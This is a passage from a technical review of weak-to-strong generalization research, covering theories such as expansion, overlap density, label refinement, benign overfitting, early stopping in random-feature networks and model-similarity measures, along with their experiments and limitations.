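Suppose that α = 0.4, c = 0.9, Dₕ = 0.35 and Dₒ = ρ = 0.05. The student is correct and robust on at least 90% of the correctly labelled overlap examples, so by expansion it corrects at least 0.9 × 90% = 81% of the teacher's mistakes on hard-only examples. These corrections account for at least 0.324 of the 0.35 disagreement, which leaves at most 0.026 for new mistakes. Uncorrected mistakes add at most 0.076, so the student's error on hard-only examples is at most about 0.10. With c = 0.5, the bound would be 0.39, just below the teacher's error of 0.4.

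Shin and colleagues acknowledge that this result largely follows from the earlier framework. Overlap density doesn't appear in the bound. Every quantity is a rate within one group of examples, so for given values of these rates and c, the bound is the same whether overlap examples make up 1% of the data or 50%. The case for density rests on a separate, informal argument that the student can learn the hard pattern only from overlap examples, so their number matters more than the size of the whole dataset.

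### Does more overlap produce better students?

Real examples don't come marked as easy or hard, so Shin and colleagues estimate the groups in three steps:

1. Sort the examples by the teacher's confidence, find the point where the scores change abruptly, and count everything below it as hard-only.
2. For each remaining example, compute its greatest similarity to any hard-only example, using a neural network's last-layer activations.
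3. Find the abrupt change in these similarities, and count examples above it as overlap and those below it as easy-only.

In the main experiment, Qwen1.5 0.5B taught Llama 3 8B on 19 datasets, with training limited to a final linear layer. The researchers varied the estimated share of overlap examples in the training set from 0% to 100%. They did the same on nine weak-supervision datasets, where a model that combines several crude labelling rules taught a four-layer network. The student's accuracy generally rose with the overlap share.

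Shin and colleagues describe three regimes. With low overlap the student does worse than its teacher, with medium overlap it does about as well or slightly better, and with high overlap it approaches a student trained on correct labels. However, the low-overlap regime also includes cases where overlap detection is too noisy. A student's failure on a dataset therefore doesn't count against the theory, because noisy detection could always explain it.

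Training-set size could also have distorted the results, because a dataset with few overlap examples cannot provide a large training set made up only of them. The reported sizes suggest that the researchers used one training-set size per dataset, equal to the size of the smaller group, overlap or non-overlap. If so, size does not explain the rise within a dataset, but it could affect comparisons between datasets, since the training sets had about 660 examples for PAWS and 2,380 for CosmosQA.

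I find label quality more worrying. The teacher had low confidence on most of the non-overlap group, about 86% of it on HellaSwag and 90% on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. Raising the overlap share removes these examples, so the student may improve simply because its labels are cleaner. Comparing overlap examples with easy-only examples, which the teacher also labels reliably, could rule this out.

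Shin and colleagues made that comparison only on synthetic data, where the teacher performed at chance on hard-only examples. Adding overlap examples helped the student mostly on hard-only examples, where adding easy-only examples did not help. Both additions enlarged the training set, so size alone cannot explain the difference.

The results on real data support a link between estimated overlap and accuracy, but they don't test the theorem, because none of the experiments measured c.

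Shin and colleagues propose collecting data from sources with a high overlap density. Their algorithm samples each source once, then repeatedly picks the source with the highest score, which is its estimated overlap density plus a bonus that is larger for rarely sampled sources. With two sources at densities of 0.9 and 0.1, the algorithm produced better students than random sampling on datasets such as Amazon Polarity and DREAM, though they say they do not expect this everywhere. They also built the two sources with the same detection method that the algorithm uses to choose between them, which makes the task easier than with real sources.

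### When the teacher conveys a concept

In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (May 2024), Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues are much less optimistic about training on weak labels. They describe Lang and colleagues' paper, from the same month, as simultaneous work.

In their model, a pretrained student is a mixture of concepts, such as different personas, and the aim is to make it use only one. The teacher uses the right concept but performs it badly. When they told Falcon 7B to answer as a pirate and asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it replied in pirate style that John Wayne did. GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer, Paul Newman.

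Fine-tuning on such answers transfers the errors along with the style. Somerstep and colleagues model it as a regression with a pull of strength η back towards the pretrained model. If the teacher's squared error is T and the pretrained model's is P, then

student's error ≥ T/(1 + η)² + η²P/(1 + η)² + a term that is never negative

The student keeps the teacher's errors if the pull is weak and ends up with the wrong mixture of concepts if it is strong. When T = P = 1, setting η = 1 makes the first two terms add up to 0.5, and no choice of η brings the error to zero.

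With enough data, the student in this example would still be more accurate than its teacher, because the average of two different predictors with equal squared error always has a smaller squared error than either of them. Somerstep and colleagues disagree with Lang and colleagues partly about what counts as success. They hold that weak-to-strong generalization truly occurs only if the student also outperforms the strong model as it was before training on weak labels.

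In their alternative, label refinement, they put some of the teacher's examples in the strong model's prompt, have it write new answers to the remaining training questions, and fine-tune it on those answers. The examples only need to convey the concept, because the strong model supplies the content. In theory, the weight on wrong concepts shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt, and more slowly for a worse teacher. The proof assumes that the model treats the examples as independent, which they admit is a strong assumption.

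They tested the pirate task with four small teachers. GPT-4o graded the students' answers from 1 to 10 for content and style on two sets of 100 questions. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, averaged over the teachers. Bootstrapping means that the teacher trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then trained GPT-4o-mini. The last row shows the results of a substitute for OpenAI's confidence term, which the researchers could not apply because they had no access to the model's weights.

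| Method | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label refinement | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Bootstrapping | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Teacher's and student's own answers together | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

On mathematics problems, plain fine-tuning on weak answers often made GPT-3.5-Turbo substantially worse, while refinement improved it. For GPT-4o-mini, refinement beat plain fine-tuning but brought only limited gains. Refinement falls outside the usual definition of weak-to-strong generalization because the student trains on labels that the strong model wrote.

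Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, found that refinement is limited because the strong model has to infer the concept from the examples in its prompt and may infer the wrong one. If it does so for 10% of prompts, 10% of the refined labels come from the wrong concept, and refining more questions doesn't help. This is compatible with the 2024 theorem, in which the error disappears only as the number of examples in each prompt grows.

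Somerstep and colleagues also describe an idealized procedure that converges to the correct answer. It separates the concepts in the strong model's output, matches them to those in the teacher's labels, and combines the strong model's version of each concept with the proportions found in the teacher's data. This works only if the concepts are distinct enough to separate and match. In a small test on personas, they clustered the strong model's answers and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the cluster closest to the teacher's answers. The student learned the persona without losing accuracy, while refinement also preserved accuracy but transferred only part of the persona. They assumed, however, that the strong model already produced the desired persona some of the time, and they say the procedure may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

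### When pretraining supplies the skill

If the teacher only has to convey the task, the student's skill must come from pretraining. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of conversation in an unfamiliar language. Vocabulary and grammar are easy to learn but specific to the task, while logical reasoning is hard to learn but useful for many tasks. In their model, the correct output is the sum of an easy and a hard function, each depending on one direction in the input:

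y = fₑ(βₑ · x) + fₕ(βₕ · x)

The easy function has a linear trend, unlike the hard one. A teacher that starts from random weights and takes one gradient step on correct labels learns the easy direction but not the hard one. The student starts with the hard direction in its weights, and Moniri and Hassani prove that one gradient step on the teacher's labels adds the easy direction without erasing the hard one. The theorem concerns the directions in the student's first layer, so it doesn't show that the student's predictions are more accurate. Their simulations cover only linear models.

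In their linear results, a student can beat its teacher in two other ways. Both use ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. In the first, the teacher's penalty is too small, so the teacher has fitted noise, and the student's penalty removes some of it. This needs no pretraining, but it can't work if the teacher's penalty is at or above its best value. In the second, pretraining has given the student a direction that resembles the correct one, and the student's penalty favours that direction. If the resemblance is close enough, the student can beat even a teacher with the best possible penalty.

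Two papers from May 2026 study pretraining more closely. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models pretraining as principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation in unlabelled data. In this model, the correct output depends on a single direction and has no linear or quadratic trend. A student that starts from random weights learns essentially nothing, even from correct labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to the dimension. If pretraining places the student close enough to the correct direction, training on weak labels keeps it nearby, and the bound on its distance from that direction falls to a floor that depends on the teacher's bias.

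The theorem does not quite show that the teacher's labels produce the gain. If the teacher lies outside the region around the correct direction that the theorem covers, then even before fine-tuning the pretrained student is closer to that direction than the teacher is. If the teacher lies inside, the bound can't establish that the student beats the teacher, because the bound's floor is at least twice the teacher's squared distance from the correct direction. The training gradient is zero at the teacher's position, so the paper's convexity condition puts the teacher within φ/μ of the correct direction, where φ is the limit on the teacher's bias and μ is the curvature, while the floor is at least 2φ²/μ².

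The experiments provide more direct evidence that pretraining matters. Yao and colleagues used 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students, with models of about one billion parameters as teachers. They trained only a linear layer on each frozen checkpoint to model rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. Students from the earliest checkpoints, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, did worse than their teachers. Later students did better than their teachers, and accuracy then levelled off.

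Across the Pythia checkpoints, linear-probe accuracy, which measures how easily a linear classifier can read a concept from the model's features, explained about 90% of the variation in the student's performance on harmlessness. A close relationship is expected because the student was itself a linear classifier on those features. The result supports Burns and colleagues' suggestion that the student draws on representations from pretraining, but it does not explain why the student departs from the teacher's wrong labels.

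Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, classify Lang and colleagues' theory as an abstract framework that doesn't analyse gradient-based training. They set out to analyse such training over many steps. In their model, the correct reward is a sum of functions for separate tasks, each depending on one direction. Pretraining has given the student the low-dimensional subspace that contains each direction, but not the direction itself. The teacher is a small network specialized in one task.

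They prove that the student finds that task's direction from on the order of s^(3/2) examples, up to logarithmic factors, where s is the dimension of the subspace, not of the whole input. The student also retains the directions for other tasks if it has enough neurons devoted to them. In a simulation with 1,024 input dimensions and s = 128, the target neurons reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the target direction within 10,000 steps, and the neurons for the other task stayed at about 1.0. With standard fine-tuning on correct labels, the target neurons had not converged after 20 million steps, and neurons for the other task had drifted towards the target direction.

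This advantage comes from differences in the training setup, not from the weak labels. The weak-to-strong student trained on inputs concentrated in the relevant subspace and on a nonlinear transformation of the teacher's output, whereas standard fine-tuning used inputs from all directions and untransformed labels. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the student finds the target direction more accurately than its teacher, because its bound on the student's error is never smaller than the teacher's error. Awano and Suzuki count the student as stronger because it learns the teacher's task while keeping features for other tasks, and the teacher never had those features.

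## Does a strong student really fail to copy its teacher's mistakes?

The expansion account applies only if the student can't reproduce its teacher's errors without making new ones. A strong enough student arguably can. If a large network can represent everything a small one computes, the function that best fits the teacher's labels is the teacher itself, and with enough labels training should find it. On this view, weak-to-strong generalization should fade as the gap between the models grows. Burns and colleagues did sometimes see their students learn to mimic the teacher.

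The expansion guarantee covers only robust students. A student that copies its teacher perfectly is not robust where mislabelled examples have correctly labelled neighbours, so it is outside the theorem's scope and doesn't refute it. Lang and colleagues also point to a 2021 study by Stanton and colleagues, in which students with the capacity to match their teachers did not match them exactly, possibly because optimization was difficult. They present expansion and robustness as an attempt to capture whatever prevents exact copying, whether that is the training process or the choice of student class.

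So a student's capacity alone does not determine whether it copies its teacher's mistakes. But the reply does not explain why training should produce a robust student, or show whether it would still do so with a larger student or a longer run. Other theories derive the failure to copy from how the student trains, but only for much simpler models.

### Fitting every label without copying the teacher

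*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025), which lists Lang and colleagues' paper as concurrent work, studies a setting in which the student can represent its teacher exactly. The inputs are Gaussian features, and the correct label is the sign of the input's component along one fixed direction. The teacher learns from n correct labels and then labels m new examples for the student. Both models are linear and have more features than training examples, so many weightings fit all the labels. Each model uses the one with the smallest weights. Gradient descent from zero reaches the same solution.

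The student therefore reproduces every wrong label in its training set. It can still differ from the teacher on new inputs, because m labels do not determine a function of more than m features. A few of the student's features have high variance, among them the one that decides the correct label, and a great many have low variance. The smallest-weights solution picks up the true pattern through the high-variance features and spreads the rest of the fit thinly over the others, where it has little effect on a new input. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. If λ is the ratio of surviving signal to noise in the student's predictions, then

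student's accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(λ)/π

A ratio of 1 gives 75%, and a ratio of 10 gives about 97%.

The theorem describes what happens as n grows. The student has nᵖ features, of which nʳ have high variance, and a larger q makes those stand out less. The same letters with a subscript w describe the teacher, and the number of weak labels is m = nᵘ. In the range that the theorem covers, the student's accuracy approaches 100% if

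u > q_w + r_w − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r))

and falls to random guessing if u is below that threshold. The teacher itself can be close to random guessing in both cases.

Wu and Sahai simulated one case on each side, with n = 50. In the first, the student had about 2,500 features and the teacher about 240. The threshold was u = 1, and the student's accuracy rose as it received more weak labels. In the second, the student had about 350 features, with more high-variance directions. The threshold was then 1.7, which is beyond the range the theorem covers, so the theorem predicts failure throughout that range.

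This separates the effect of a bigger student from the effect of more weak labels, which the objection treats as one. Giving the student more features never raises the threshold, so in this model a bigger student does not start imitating its teacher, though extra features also make the high-variance directions stand out more. More weak labels help at first, but Wu and Sahai expect imitation once the labels far outnumber the student's features. They expect it with fewer labels if the direction the teacher wrongly relies on stands out moderately in the student's features. They have proved neither claim, but both agree with the objection.

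### Stopping before the student learns the mistakes

A student with unlimited labels from its teacher need not copy the teacher if training stops in time. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the second. The student is stronger than the teacher only because it is wider. It has no pretraining, and its training starts from zero and stops early. If it trains to convergence, it copies the teacher.

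Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse the same set-up in the limit that the objection describes, with an infinitely wide student and unlimited weak labels. One can write the teacher's output as a sum of patterns eᵢ with sizes gᵢ. After training for time t, the student's output is

Σ (1 − e^(−ψᵢt)) · gᵢ · eᵢ

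where ψᵢ is the speed at which the student learns pattern i. At t = 5, for instance, it has learned over 99% of a pattern with speed 1 and about 5% of a pattern with speed 0.01. Simple patterns are fast and complex ones slow. The teacher's errors lie mostly among patterns at the edge of its capacity, so a student that stops at the right moment has learned the task and few of the errors. As t goes to infinity every factor goes to 1, and the student becomes the teacher.

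The condition for success depends on how complex the correct function is. Suppose the inputs have dimension d, the teacher has d^α neurons, and the correct function is a single pattern of degree k (roughly, a polynomial of degree k on a sphere). If α is larger than k, the teacher can learn the function with an error of order d^−(α−k). A student that stops training soon after learning patterns of degree k has an error of the order of the teacher's error squared. For α = 3 and k = 2, the teacher's error is of order 1/d and the student's is of order 1/d². If the student stops before learning patterns of degree k, it misses the function. If it continues until it has learned patterns of degree α, it copies the teacher's error and loses its advantage.

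No stopping time does better than the square. Medvedev and colleagues proved a lower bound of this order, and Oliveira and Paquette show that students can attain it. A slightly weaker version takes only a few lines. Scale the correct function to have squared size 1. The best teacher of a given width, with error L, then has squared size 1 − L. The student starts at zero and each of its patterns only grows towards the teacher's, so its size never exceeds √(1 − L). It therefore stays at least 1 − √(1 − L) away from the correct function, and

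student's error ≥ (1 − √(1 − L))² ≥ L²/4

With a teacher error of 0.1, the student's error can't fall below about 0.0026. This bound assumes that the student starts from zero. A pretrained student may start closer to the correct function than its teacher is, and the bound does not limit its gain. The bound also doesn't conflict with Wu and Sahai's result for a nearly random teacher, because that result concerns accuracy, and a prediction can have the right sign while being far too small.

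Functions made of several patterns are harder, since each pattern has its own best stopping time. Oliveira and Paquette give an example with a teacher of d⁵ neurons and a correct function that is almost entirely of degree two, with a tiny part of degree four. The teacher's error is of order d⁻³, but the best student reaches only d⁻⁵ rather than d⁻⁶, because by the time it has learned the degree-four part it has also copied some of the teacher's errors on the degree-two part. If the teacher has only d³ neurons, the degree-four part is beyond its capacity. When that part makes up a share of order 1/d of the function, both teacher and student have errors of order 1/d, and the student improves on the teacher by at most a constant factor.

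So a student of this kind can remove errors that depend on the teacher's particular random features, but it can't supply knowledge the teacher never had. The exact rates also depend on the assumption that the random features behave like Gaussian ones. Oliveira and Paquette support this assumption with simulations in up to 28 dimensions.

In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) had a linear convolutional network teach a nonlinear two-layer one. They found two regimes, and in the one with abundant data, early stopping again improves the student. Yao and colleagues accept that regularization or capacity can produce weak-to-strong generalization without pretraining, but argue that pretraining is the mechanism that matters in practice for language models.

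These results partly fill the gap in the expansion account. A student that has learned only simple patterns gives similar outputs at nearby points, so it is robust if a point's neighbours are the points close to it. This is an inference from the mathematics, and it does not necessarily hold for text, where two paraphrases may share few words. Whether a language model treats paraphrases alike depends on its representation, which the random-feature theory does not describe.

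### Criticisms of the expansion assumptions

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) make the most explicit published criticism in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They object that Lang and colleagues, and later Shin and colleagues, assume a generalized form of adversarial robustness and attribute correction "solely to underfitting", meaning that the student does not fit the wrong labels in its training set. This leaves out benign overfitting, which they consider particularly relevant because large networks often fit their training data completely and still generalize.

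The criticism is stronger against the informal explanation than against the theorem. In Theorem 4.1, D measures disagreement with the teacher over the whole distribution of labelled inputs, not just the training examples. A student could therefore fit every training label, disagree with its teacher on new inputs, and still satisfy the theorem's conditions. The informal explanation, however, is that copying a mistake raises the student's error on other training examples. If the student can fit all its training labels, copying causes no such increase, and something else must explain why it is robust on new inputs.

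Theorem 4.1 is also of little use in Wu and Sahai's extreme case, where the teacher is close to guessing. The theorem multiplies the share of non-robust examples by 2α/(1 − 2α), where α is the teacher's error. This factor is about 0.28 when α is 0.11 but 49 when α is 0.49, and at the higher error even a few inconsistent labels make the bound too loose to be useful.

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that expansion is hard to measure. Checking it for all possible sets of examples is coNP-complete, so there is probably no efficient method. Their theorems require expansion only for sets that some student could produce, and they leave open whether checking only those sets is any easier.

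Another problem is that the definitions leave the choice of neighbourhood open. If each input's only neighbour is itself, every student is perfectly robust, but expansion is zero because a correctly labelled group has no neighbours in the mislabelled group. If all inputs of a class are neighbours, expansion is as large as it can be, but only a student that gives the whole class one label is fully robust. Useful neighbourhoods lie between these extremes, and the theory gives no rule for choosing one. Someone who knows that a student has improved could therefore search for a neighbourhood that makes the improvement look predictable. A convincing test would require fixing the neighbourhood for every dataset before looking at the student's accuracy.

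### Tests on language models

Xue and colleagues' alternative requires no choice of neighbourhood. They treat fine-tuning as fitting a linear function on fixed representations and ask how far a student trained on weak labels departs from the same student trained on correct ones. Only the principal directions of each representation matter, roughly those that can be estimated reliably from a sample of the data. The student copies the teacher's errors where they fall in directions that the teacher's representation lacks and the student's covers well. Errors outside the student's principal directions do not carry over to new inputs, no matter how closely the student fits its training labels.

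Li and Cai give a numerical example of the same effect for linear students. In two cases the teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the teachers' large errors lie outside what the student can represent.

Computing the size of this overlap requires no labels for the task, which makes the measure far more practical than expansion. Xue and colleagues tested it on eight datasets, using 150 small transformers to predict properties of molecules and 52 large language models on five language tasks. They report that the overlap correlated strongly with the student's performance, including when they fine-tuned entire language models, a case the linear theory does not strictly cover.

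This is good evidence that representations help determine which mistakes a student copies, and it comes from many more models than Lang and colleagues' single linear student. But it doesn't count against expansion. A representation may leave out the teacher's errors because it places paraphrases close together, and a linear student on top of it would then also be robust. Separating the two accounts would require pairs of students with similar overlap but different consistency across paraphrases, or the reverse.

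Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at predictions instead of representations. Their measure of similarity, CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if they were independent but equally accurate:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a teacher is right on 70% of two-choice questions and a student on 80%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of questions. If they actually agree on 81%, κ is (0.81 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62) = 0.5. The full measure uses the models' probabilities and, on questions with more than two options, counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

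In 180 training runs, covering 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their teachers (p < 0.01). Goel and colleagues attribute the gains to the two models' complementary knowledge, which shows up as differences in their predictions. This fits the pretraining accounts, in which the student has knowledge of its own. It fits less well with the random-feature model as a complete explanation, because the student in that model has no such knowledge.

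The result does little to distinguish between the other theories. Under the misfit account, the student's gain comes from disagreeing with its teacher, and under the expansion account, the student has to disagree with its teacher to correct it. The relationship is also a correlation across tasks, and it could arise because a student that knows much more than its teacher will tend both to differ more from it and to have more room to improve, even after CAPA's adjustment for accuracy.

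Goel and colleagues' finding can be true alongside that of Xue and colleagues, who found that a student does worse when its representation covers what the teacher's lacks. Goel and colleagues measure the student's gain over the teacher, while Xue and colleagues measure how far the student falls short of what it could have learned from correct labels. If a teacher has an error of 0.30, one student might reach 0.20 when correct labels would have given it 0.05. A second student, with better and more distinctive features, might reach 0.18 when correct labels would have given it 0.01. The second student has both the larger gain (0.12 against 0.10) and the larger shortfall (0.17 against 0.15).

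Goel and colleagues also found that language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If this holds for teachers and students, gains could shrink without any copying, because the student would share its teacher's mistakes before training begins. This problem could arise even if the gap between the two models stayed the same, whereas the original objection concerns a widening gap.

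### When the teacher relies on a spurious correlation

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in general, such as a background that usually appears with one kind of bird. A teacher that relies on it makes systematic errors on the groups that break the pattern. These errors are a harder test for the student than scattered mistakes.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) gives a theory of this case for fine-tuning. It splits the errors of both teacher and student into a part from noisy labels and a part from spurious correlations, which arises when the mix of groups differs between training and test. How much the student inherits depends on how similarly the two models encode the features that distinguish the groups. The less similar the encodings, the fewer of these features the student picks up from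 its teacher. This agrees with Goel and colleagues' results and extends the representation account to a shift in the data.

In the expansion account, this case shows that whether a student corrects its teacher's mistakes depends heavily on which examples count as neighbours. If a teacher labels birds by their background, cropping or brightening a photograph leaves its mistake in place. The mislabelled photographs then have only mislabelled neighbours, so robustness does not lead the student to correct them. The student needs neighbours that differ in the feature the teacher misuses but have the same true class, such as the same bird against another background. Lang and colleagues could construct such neighbours for film reviews because they knew the teacher's two words. With a language model as teacher, one would first have to find out which features it misuses.
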